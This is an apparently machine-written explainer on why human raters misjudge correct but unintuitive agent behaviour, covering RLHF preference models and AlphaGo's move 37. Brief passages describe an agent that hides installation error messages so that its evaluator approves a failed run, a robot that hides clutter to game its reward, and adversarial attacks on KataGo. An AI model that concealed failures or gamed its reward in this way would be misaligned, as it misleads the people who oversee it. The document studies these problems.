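# Why human evaluators misjudge correct but unintuitive behaviour in learned agents

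## What makes an action correct, unintuitive and misjudged

A learned agent is a computer system that acquired its behaviour through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include programs that play Go, many robot controllers, and assistants that run on large language models. People often supply part of the training signal. An evaluator is anyone who rates, compares, corrects or stops the agent's behaviour. Evaluators mark what the agent does as good or bad, and training makes the behaviour they mark as good more common.

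Evaluators sometimes mark down an action because they cannot see its purpose, even though it serves the goal well. They also sometimes approve an action that looks good but fails. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, since an evaluator who becomes more suspicious of odd behaviour will usually catch more bad actions but also reject more good ones.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

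Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An agent takes actions in an environment, which changes in response. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores a single step. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

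The return is the total reward over a stretch of behaviour. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that the agent gains more by reaching the goal sooner. In Murphy's example, the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, minus the value of the situation. If the advantage is positive, the action has a higher expected return than the agent would get on average from the same situation.

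### Correct for an objective, unintuitive to a person

An action is correct under a stated objective when no available alternative has a higher expected return. Because the definition uses expected return, a correct action can still turn out badly, as when a bet at good odds loses.

An action can be correct under the stated reward without being what the designer wanted. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose designer wants everything put where it belongs, but whose reward only penalises visible clutter. The robot can score perfectly by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. An evaluator who marks this down because it isn't what the designer wanted has made no mistake. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation produces both real discoveries and exploits like this one, so a behaviour's strangeness is weak evidence either way.

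Whether an action is correct also depends on how well the agent can carry it through. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example with a quick path near a cliff and a slower path. A skilled driver should take the quick path. But if the trained agent would drive off the cliff after learning to prefer that path, the person labelling the two paths does better to prefer the slower one.

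Whether an action is unintuitive depends on who is evaluating it. An action is unintuitive to someone who, given what they know and have seen, either cannot tell how it serves the objective or expects it to do damage. The same action may be obvious to someone else, or to the same person a few years later. Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016, shocked Go players, but they now treat the idea as ordinary Go knowledge.

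### A path along a cliff

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. The path along a cliff edge has a true return of 8, and a detour well away from the edge has a true return of 4. The ground at the edge is firm and the agent never slips, so the edge path is correct. If the agent currently takes each route half the time, its value at the fork is 6, so the edge path has an advantage of +2 and the detour has an advantage of −2.

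An evaluator might wrongly believe that the edge path carries a one in ten chance of a fall, which is worth −100. This evaluator wants exactly what the designer wants, is right about how bad a fall would be, and sees both routes from start to finish. The one false belief is still enough to make the detour look better.

Cliff worlds are a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, and people have also judged routes through them in experiments. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 participants to help plan routes for a character called Elfie, who has to fetch a cookie from the far side of a grid with 12 to 25 holes. Each step has a reward of -1, the cookie +10 and a hole -100. The participants never saw Elfie walk, so they saw nothing that could correct their beliefs about the ground.

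### Four outcomes

Crossing what is true with what the evaluator decides gives four cases.

| | Evaluator marks it good | Evaluator marks it bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is correct** | Right approval | False rejection |
| **Action is wrong** | False approval | Right rejection |

Marking down the edge path is a false rejection. If the ground were slippery but the evaluator thought it was firm, approving the path would be a false approval.

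Automated discovery programs have proposed experiments in quantum optics that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated, according to Dharna and colleagues. The initial dismissal was a false rejection. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of false approval, in which an agent tries to install software for a user. The installation fails and the agent suppresses the error messages. The evaluator sees only a clean log, and so prefers this run to an equally failed one that shows its errors.

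An evaluator who compares two behaviours and picks the worse one makes both errors at once. Preferring the detour, for example, means rejecting the better path and approving the worse one. The number of wrong comparisons therefore cannot show whether the evaluator tends to be too suspicious or too credulous. Judgements of single actions can show this, but only if both errors are counted, because an evaluator who approves everything makes no false rejections but also approves every incorrect action.

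### Why counting needs an independent truth

An evaluator cannot find false rejections from their own records alone, because every rejection looked right to them when they made it. Identifying the false ones requires a source of truth independent of the evaluator's judgement.

A game score is the cleanest measure of whether an action is correct. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's comparisons of short clips of the behaviour. They hid the true score from the agents and used it only to grade the result. They also ran the same training with artificial labels generated from the score. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the artificial ones to just as efficient. On one task human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instruction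 to prefer a robot that was standing upright was a useful hint. These results are a good measure of how human labelling affects learning overall, but they do not isolate false rejections, because people compared clips rather than judging whether each action was correct.

In a small world, exhaustive search can establish which action is correct. A computer can calculate the best route through a grid, and Shaheen and colleagues did so twice for each of their 20 maps, once for firm ground and once for ground where an agent on a tile next to a hole has a one in three chance of slipping towards the hole. In mathematics, a formal proof can establish correctness, since a proof checker accepts or rejects each step whether or not a human reader understands its purpose.

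A later outcome is the most widely available evidence about whether an action was correct, and the weakest. An action that succeeds nine times in ten still sometimes fails, and a reckless one sometimes succeeds, so judging an action takes many repetitions or a good estimate of the odds. Actions that evaluators reject also tend never to be tried, so their outcomes stay unknown. Shaheen and colleagues note that a risk-averse person may keep the agent from ever trying the action that would have revealed how the environment works.

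Having none of these available is a more serious problem than it may seem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator who cannot observe the truth about the question the agent answers. The best they can honestly do is reward answers that match their own best guess. The paper proves that if this guess is sometimes wrong in a way that an agent could learn to predict, a robustly capable agent will generalise in undesirable ways. A second evaluator helps only if their errors differ from the first's. If ten evaluators all wrongly believe that the cliff edge is slippery, their agreement will not reveal the mistake.

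We can reliably measure how often evaluators reject correct actions only where there is an outside check on correctness, such as in games, mathematics, programs with thorough tests and small simulated worlds. We can only guess how far those measurements apply to tasks such as giving advice on running a business.

### Forms of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme covers most of the ways evaluators pass judgement. Each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and each option stands for a trajectory, or whole course of behaviour. The person picks the option whose trajectory they think has the highest return. The table applies this scheme to the evaluator at the cliff.

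| Feedback | What the evaluator does | What the learning algorithm takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives the edge path a bad mark | The route the evaluator expected has a higher return than the route the agent took |
| Comparison | Picks the detour over the edge path | The detour has a higher return |
| Correction | Drags the planned route away from the edge | The altered route has a higher return than the original |
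| Stop | Switches the agent off near the edge | Standing still from that moment on has a higher return than carrying on |

In the rating row, a punishment means "I expected something else, and it was better". For an unintuitive action, the first half is true almost by definition, and the algorithm assumes the second half without checking it. The stop row is even harsher, because it treats the evaluator at the cliff as having said that an agent frozen in place does better than one that completes the best available route.

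People seem to rate an action against what they expect from the particular learner, which is closer to advantage than to return. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a virtual dog over three episodes and rated every action on a slider. The dog's earlier behaviour varied between groups, and the study compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the last episode. Ratings tended to be positive when the earlier behaviour had been bad and negative otherwise. A negative rating may therefore mean only that the action was worse than the learner's usual behaviour, so anyone counting false rejections from ratings has to know whether evaluators were judging the action on its own merits or against that behaviour.

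In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the limiting case of this scheme, in which the person always picks the option with the higher return. Each comparison, correction or stop then gives one inequality that the reward function must satisfy. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the possible reward functions further than the other forms of feedback do. When feedback is interpreted this way, a false rejection reverses an inequality and rules out the true reward function along with many false ones.

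### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts these judgements to work. The difficulty it solves is cost. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can mark all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
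2. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who says which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far.

People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. But the reward model extends each human judgement, correct or mistaken, to many situations that no human looked at.

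Developers of language models use a longer version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) surveys. They fine-tune the model on example answers, fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimise the policy against that reward model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Others replace the human judge with another AI system or with a program that checks the answers. Using a program avoids the evaluator's misjudgement, but it works only for tasks that already have an independent standard of correctness.

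### The comparison formula

To fit a reward model, the designer needs a rule that connects returns to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Lang and colleagues give, the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

where G is the return. The right-hand side is the logistic function of β times the difference in return, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The parameter β sets how closely the person's choices follow the returns. At β = 0 they toss a coin. At β = 1, a lead of 1 in return wins the comparison 73% of the time and a lead of 2 wins it 88% of the time. At β = 3, a lead of 1 already wins 95% of the time.

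Errors under this formula are frequent when the options are close and rare when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters also make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random. In both cases, an algorithm can still find the best policy if there are enough comparisons and the evaluator sees everything. As Lang and colleagues recount, the choice probabilities then determine the return of every behaviour up to a constant, which is all the algorithm needs.

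An evaluator's mistakes average out in this formula because, as long as β is positive, the better option wins more than half the time. The formula can therefore describe a careless evaluator, but not one who reliably prefers the worse option, as the evaluator at the cliff does even over a thousand comparisons. No positive β reproduces those choices with returns of 8 and 4, so an algorithm that fits the formula to them must assign the detour the higher return. To model such an evaluator, Lang and colleagues replace the true return of each behaviour with the return the evaluator expects, given the evaluator's observations and beliefs.

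## Expert reactions to strong but unfamiliar moves in Go and other games

In games, strong programs can re-examine any position, which provides the outside check needed to find good moves that people wrongly rejected. The people judging are often among the best players in the world, so ignorance of the basics can't explain their mistakes.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Nobody can check more than a sliver of the possible games, so players rely on recognising patterns. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes how they talk of "light" and "heavy" shapes and of aji, the possibilities still latent in a group of stones. Proverbs carry much of this knowledge. One that Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote is that the fourth line from the edge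 gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat. (Influence is the effect that stones have on the area around them.)

Fan Hui, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then advised the team that built it. Fan (2016) writes in *Challenge Match* that the hardest part of judging a position for professionals is finding a reference point to compare each variation with. An unfamiliar move usually lacks the reference point that a familiar pattern supplies.

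AlphaGo judged moves differently. Its policy network began by learning to predict human moves from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games. Its value network, trained on positions from games that the program played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from any position. A tree search then tried out sequences of moves, using both networks. In simplified form, each pass of the search followed the move *a* with the highest

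Q(a) + c × P(a) / (1 + N(a))

where Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term. Moves that look natural to people have a high P, so the search tries them early. But the bonus shrinks with every try. After about 3,000 tries, a move with a P of 0.3 has no more bonus left than an untried move with a P of 0.0001.

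The search can therefore choose an improbable move, but only if its estimated result is very good. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that such an estimate must have come from self-play, since the parts trained on human games would not have produced it. Bailey also found nothing in the published design that guarantees the search tries every legal move at least once.

### Playing for the win and ignoring the margin

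If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the expected return of a move is the probability of winning after it, regardless of the margin. In Scientific American's example, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50. If every loss is by ten, the first option has an average margin of 0.8 and the second 41. Someone who judges by territory sees a player give up about 40 points for nothing, although the move is correct for the program's training objective.

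Go players call such moves slack. In the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017, transcribed by Coconote), one speaker says AlphaGo's slack moves showed that players had been using the score as a proxy for the chance of winning. The score is usually a reasonable proxy, because a player with a big lead can make a mistake and still win. It works badly for a player who is already ahead, because taking more territory often means not settling a fight that the player could have settled.

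Observers find it hard to stop treating territory as a proxy for winning. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a reposted Wired article, says that self-play training rewarded "the most territory on the board". In the film, a member of the DeepMind team tells the commentators during game two that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and did not care about the margin. He also agrees that a slow-looking move was a small sign that the program's estimate of that probability was high. A viewer who knew the objective could therefore treat such a move as weak evidence that AlphaGo was winning.

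### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, made its famous move about an hour into game two.

Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo replied at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line further from the edge. This is a shoulder hit, a move that presses a stone towards the side of the board. Players rarely make one on the fifth line because it lets the opponent take a deep strip of territory along the edge. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the week of the match, the commentator Michael Redmond thought P7 would be a more normal reply because it supported the black stones at the lower right. The blogger's first impression was of a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side.

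Retellings of how experts reacted to AlphaGo's move tend to blur who thought what. Hassabis (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that "professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake". The Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity* quotes the two commentators on the main English broadcast. Chris Garlock said "I thought it was a mistake", while Redmond called it a very strange move and said he didn't know whether it was good or bad. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) lists Redmond as a 9-dan professional, the top rank, and Garlock as a 3-dan of the American Go Association. The best-known rejection therefore came from the weaker player, while the professional suspended judgement.

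If *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* is right, Redmond's first reaction was less neutral, because he thought the move was a transmission error. Someone in the film is blunter than either commentator, saying that humans would never play the move because it's bad: "It's just bad. We don't know why." The speaker was judging by pattern and couldn't put a reason into words.

Retellings have also exaggerated Lee's reaction. The Daily Herald reported that he stared at the board, left the room, and took almost 16 minutes to reply. In the film, he was already outside smoking when the stone was played. If the film is right, he didn't leave because the move shocked him, though shock probably explains why he took so long to reply.

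Opinions of the shoulder hit changed quickly. Fan Hui called it beautiful and said he had never seen a human play it. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that it helped earlier moves that had also looked odd. At move 13, AlphaGo had played elsewhere when professionals would extend along the bottom, and its move 15 was a probe that players usually save for much later. These stones worked together with move 29 and the shoulder hit, and AlphaGo, playing Black, ended up with ten points in that area.

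After the game, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, looked up the program's numbers and found the now widely repeated figure of one in ten thousand. This is the policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move (the P in the formula above). It measures very directly how unintuitive the move is to strong players, but not how good the move is or how likely it is to win. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search until analysis of the variations brought it to the top.

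### What stronger programs make of it

AlphaGo's win in game two doesn't prove that move 37 was the best move, or even a good one. The game lasted 211 moves, and either player could have made mistakes on many of them.

Hassabis calls move 37 decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. People who followed the game closely in 2016 were less sure. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game but then played a few slack moves. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37.

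On the other hand, Lee said that he never felt he was leading, and the commentators were not reliable judges of who was. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis told the press conference that they kept changing their minds during game two while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances rose. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that late in game one, Redmond called the game "very close" while Hassabis, who had access to AlphaGo's evaluation, was shaking his head, and that Lee then resigned.

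KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, provides a better check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played move 37. Players who have since run the position through newer versions of KataGo find that move 37 barely changes the estimated chance of winning, and that a few other moves are about as good. So move 37 was a good move, not the mistake some people called it, but it probably didn't win the game.

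KataGo is certainly stronger than its human critics. The Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat it in two games out of three in 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start (Lantz discusses the match with a Go teacher). Still, KataGo's judgement on this may not be fully reliable, because it also learned largely by playing itself and could share some of AlphaGo's errors.

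Modern Go programs have known blind spots. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* lists large fights and unusual shapes among their weaknesses. KataGo Books, a site that publishes deep opening analysis for small boards, describes a variation on the 7 by 7 board that KataGo misjudges in live analysis but evaluates correctly after longer computation. Husna (2024) found that KataGo had difficulty in Go endgames against an exact solver, which plays perfectly. These weaknesses cast little doubt on move 37, which was played in a quiet position with no large fight under way.

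### Cases from other openings and other games

Two of AlphaGo's later habits broke more established rules than move 37 did. In one game that Baker and Fan describe, it played six stones in a row along the second line, the line of "only defeat", for only four points of territory. Most players would have rejected this at once. But the stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's influence from both ends and won.

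AlphaGo's other habit was to invade a corner very early at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges. Players had long considered this a mistake because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of that sequence, which gave the opponent much less influence. The old rule was sound for the standard sequence, but players had also applied it to the shorter one, which they had never examined.

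By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the early 3-3 invasion in an official game, and it has since become common. Adoption by professionals is useful evidence that a move is good, because they lose games and income if they copy bad moves. The evidence isn't fully independent, since they also copy whatever the strongest player does.

Backgammon offers a cleaner test of expert judgement. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a program called TD-Gammon by having it play against itself. With an opening roll of 4 and 1, most experts used the 1 to leave a single piece on a valuable point near home, where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of its rearmost pieces forward. Because dice decide so much in backgammon, analysts can settle such a question with a rollout, in which a program plays out the position after each move thousands of times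 with fresh dice and they compare the average results. TD-Gammon's play did better in rollouts, and experts switched to it. TD-Gammon also departed from the usual play for a roll of 2 and 1, but the two plays came out almost equal in later rollouts, so the experts had made hardly any error.

In chess, the usual proxy for the strength of a position is material, with a pawn counting as 1 and a rook as 5. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, often gave up pawns or pieces for lasting pressure that a material count doesn't capture. Conventional chess programs of the time also relied on this proxy. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, one of AlphaZero's developers described the core of Stockfish, a rival program, as a module that scored positions "according to humans". AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which is good evidence for its overall way of playing but much weaker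 evidence that any one sacrifice was sound, since a player can win a match despite a few unsound ones.

### Strange moves that were bad

In game four against Lee, AlphaGo was doing well until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone into the centre. In the film, the DeepMind team looks up the probability AlphaGo had given this move and finds it was 0.007%, or about one in 14,000. By that measure, Lee's move was as strange as move 37. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, according to Google's match diary, and its estimated chance of winning then fell sharply. It played a series of peculiar moves that lost points, and resigned after move 180.

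*Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016) reports that commentators wondered whether these moves were mistakes or more unusual strategies that would eventually work. Even in DeepMind's control room, someone suggested that the program might have a master plan, then answered "No." After three games in which odd moves had worked, people had learned to doubt themselves when a move looked bad. The trade-off between rejecting good moves and accepting bad ones had appeared in less than a week.

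The objective that explains the slack moves may also explain some of these. When a player is behind and only the result matters, it can make sense to try a move that works only if the opponent makes a mistake. The British Go Association thought AlphaGo was doing roughly this, "seemingly to test Lee". But Lee was unlikely to respond wrongly, and each attempt lost points in a game that his move had only just made close, so these moves were not good even if the objective explains them.

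Game five is harder to classify. Early on, AlphaGo let a group of its stones die. Redmond thought this was a clear mistake that lost perhaps five points, and Hassabis himself tweeted about an "initial big mistake". Fan later found in AlphaGo's data that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed when the group died (moves 58 and 59). The dead stones turned out to be useful in the next fight, and the estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68.

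Fan thinks the choice was foolish for anyone seeking the best move but did no great harm. He allows that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game there, which would make the choice an error by the program's own standard too. The only measure of the harm is AlphaGo's estimate, which had been badly wrong two days earlier. AlphaGo's win doesn't show that the choice was harmless either, since Lee made a serious mistake soon afterwards.

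The clearest bad moves came later, from programs much stronger than AlphaGo. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings well above human level, mainly by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The opponents were poor at ordinary Go and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat KataGo without computer help during the game. A spectator who correctly saw that the ring was in danger but deferred to the superhuman program would have approved a losing blunder.

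### Why these games give no error rate

These cases show that experts can reject correct moves, even in a game they have studied all their lives and with the whole board in view, but they don't show how often this happens. People remember move 37 because it was both strange and good. Nobody kept a list of the bad moves that Redmond found odd, or of the thousands of moves he judged correctly. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of positions, professionals who judge each move before they know what followed, and a strong program's estimates for comparison. They would also need to check those estimates again for positions with large fights or unusual shapes.

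The commentators' opinions also had no effect on AlphaGo, whose reward came from the result of each game. In a system trained on human ratings, Garlock's remark would have counted against the move.

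## Rating short clips without seeing what follows

Hassabis said that the stone AlphaGo played at move 37 proved useful about a hundred moves later. An evaluator who watched only that move and the next two or three would have seen Black give White territory along the edge and get nothing visible in return. People who train agents by comparing their behaviour often watch clips about this short, largely to save time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as an earlier method did, takes about ten times as much human time per comparison.

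Short clips make it hard to judge any action that brings a loss first and a larger gain later. Suppose an action loses 5 points now and gains 20 later, for a net gain of 15. A clip that ends before the gain includes only the −5, while a clip of an idle agent includes 0. An evaluator who counts only what is on the screen prefers the idle agent. An evaluator who thinks ahead may compare them correctly, but has to guess what comes next.

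### Three accounts of what a clip rating expresses

The comparison formula needs a score for each option. The score for a complete behaviour is its return. Researchers have proposed three scores for a clip, which differ in how they treat the time before and after the clip.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Partial return | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T |
| Regret | V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)) |
| Bootstrapped return | partial return + V(end) |

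Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards on the clip's T steps. V* is the value of a situation to an agent that acts perfectly from then on. V is the evaluator's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues used partial return, as did nearly everyone who worked on RLHF in the following years. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret, which measures how much the actions in the clip lost compared with the best play from the same starting point. Regret has a minus sign in the comparison formula because less of it is better. The version in the table assumes that each action's outcome is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, regret is the negative of the sum of the actions' advantages relative to perfect play, so a good bet that happens to lose has no regret. Under partial return,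 a winning lottery ticket scores well even if buying it was a bad decision.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argued for bootstrapped return, which includes an estimate of the rewards still to come. Unlike regret, bootstrapped return doesn't account for where the clip began, so an agent that plays perfectly from a lost position has no regret but a low bootstrapped return.

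### A car near a wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash when the clip starts, but it swerves and ends up with only a scrape. Suppose that a crash is worth −100 and a scrape −5, and that the crash is unavoidable by the end of the first clip.

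| | Heads for the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 |

The car that is about to crash gets the better score only under partial return. With β = 1, the comparison formula then gives a 99% chance that a person prefers it. That choice would be a false rejection of swerving, which was the correct action. Hardly anyone would make it, because people can fill in the missing second from their experience of cars, but few people have the experience to fill in what follows a shoulder hit on the fifth line in Go.

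An evaluator who judged purely by partial return would do less harm than the example suggests, because training adds up the predicted reward over a whole run, including the crash. If the evaluator sees clips of crashes and marks them as terrible, the reward model can learn that a crash is far worse than a scrape, and the agent learns to swerve. Likewise, when an action lowers the rating of one clip but brings a benefit later, the later clip is rated higher. The harm is harder to undo when the evaluator bases a rating partly on a wrong guess about what happens next and the algorithm treats that rating as reward.

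### How people compared clips of a delivery van

To find out which score people use, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had them compare clips of a van driving around a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants first drove the van themselves and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

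The researchers then measured how well each score predicted these choices, using a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to people's actual answers. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return lowered it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of 54% and 56%. Regret did better, but neither score predicts individual choices well. Answers of "same" keep the loss up, because the best prediction for them is 50%.

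Knox and colleagues also fitted the weight of each part to the data. With the reward inside the clip weighted at 1, the value of the final position got a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting position got −0.53. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the reward it collected in the clip. The weight on the starting position would be −1 under regret and 0 under bootstrapped return, so the fitted weight is about midway between the two. The researchers suspect that training or a different interface could push people towards one score or another.

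The researchers removed nearly two thirds of the participants, including everyone who made the most blatant error, and the rest knew the rules and payoffs of a small world. Attentive, informed people evidently consider what will happen after a clip ends, but because of the exclusions, the study can't show how often evaluators are wrong about it.

Treating such choices as judgements of partial return can produce a van that drives far worse than random. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving 1, a reward function fitted to the first 1,437 comparisons led to a score of 0.999 under the regret model and −12.7 under the partial return model. The low score came from a constant added to the reward for every step. Such a constant changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and then the van does best by never arriving.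 The researchers collected more comparisons to fix this, including clips in which the journey ended early. With all the data, both methods worked, though the regret method still tended to need fewer comparisons.

### Whose estimate of the future?

Regret poorly describes a mistaken evaluator. Every correct action has zero regret, so a person who chooses by regret never favours a wrong clip over a correct one, except through random noise. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise. Bootstrapped return uses the evaluator's own estimate of the value function instead of the true one, so it allows for an evaluator who wrongly rejects correct behaviour.

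Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step has a reward of -1. Path A takes one step to the left edge, and path B takes two steps towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer A. If the learning algorithm uses the correct grid and models the person as choosing by regret, it infers that the left edge itself is rewarding. If it models the choice as based on bootstrapped return, it can attribute the choice to a high V at the left edge and still infer that the person wants only the treasure. Modelling choices this way also keeps an algorithm from inferring that a chess player values capturing queens for its own sake.

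Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The person's preferences between complete futures must follow some reward function, and their preferences between clips must match their preferences between the futures they imagine following. Those imagined futures don't have to be accurate. The method also works for evaluators who judge only what is on the screen, since it can set V to zero everywhere. But it can fail if people choose by regret and have false beliefs about the environment. This is a real concern because the van data fall between the two scores.

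Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated evaluators who shared a goal but disagreed about whether a 5 by 5 grid wraps around. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares; Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for a whole Atari game. Learning is faster when both clips in a pair end in the same place, because V then cancels out.

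The simulated evaluators chose exactly as the formula prescribes, so this experiment isn't evidence that people do. Marklund and Van Roy also cite an observation by Christiano and colleagues that learned reward functions give credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. But Christiano and colleagues observed this with artificial labels, which they computed from the reward inside each clip, so evaluators' foresight can't explain it. The van study is much better evidence that people look ahead.

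More recent work examines what determines V, the value of a clip's final position. Dandekar and colleagues, in the 2025 paper with the driver near a cliff, add that this value depends on who will be driving from there. Shaheen and colleagues (2026) had people help plan routes all the way to the goal, so no part of the future was hidden and the remaining factor was people's beliefs about the terrain.

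### Why misreading the ratings often does little harm

Algorithms that assume people judge clips by partial return have worked well, which is puzzling if people partly judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. In its example, each step has a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. In one clip the agent walks towards the goal, with a regret of 0. In the other it walks away, with a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and needs two more to come back. People will tend to prefer the first clip. An algorithm that assumes partial return can fit this preference only by giving the steps different rewards, such as 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

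These numbers are the actions' advantages relative to perfect play. An agent that treats them as rewards still learns the best policy easily, because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. Treating them as rewards therefore does little harm when evaluators judge well. When they judge badly, it can stop later rewards from offsetting their mistakes. An evaluator who thinks an investment is a blunder penalises the investment itself, and if they rate later steps only as correct or incorrect, the payoff never makes up for that penalty.

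Even with good ratings, small errors in the learned rewards can cause problems. With exact advantages, the best action in every situation has a reward of 0, so no loop back to the same situation can earn a positive total reward. If errors push some rewards above 0, a loop may earn a positive total, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

The 2023 paper extends this reading to chatbots, where the rated clip is usually a single reply. Developers commonly train the model as if the conversation ended with that reply. This shortcut is easier to defend if people rate replies by how well they serve the whole conversation, because the ratings then already account for what follows. But a rater who can't see why a chatbot asked a clarifying question may still give the question a low rating.

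### Atari experiments in 2017 and 2018

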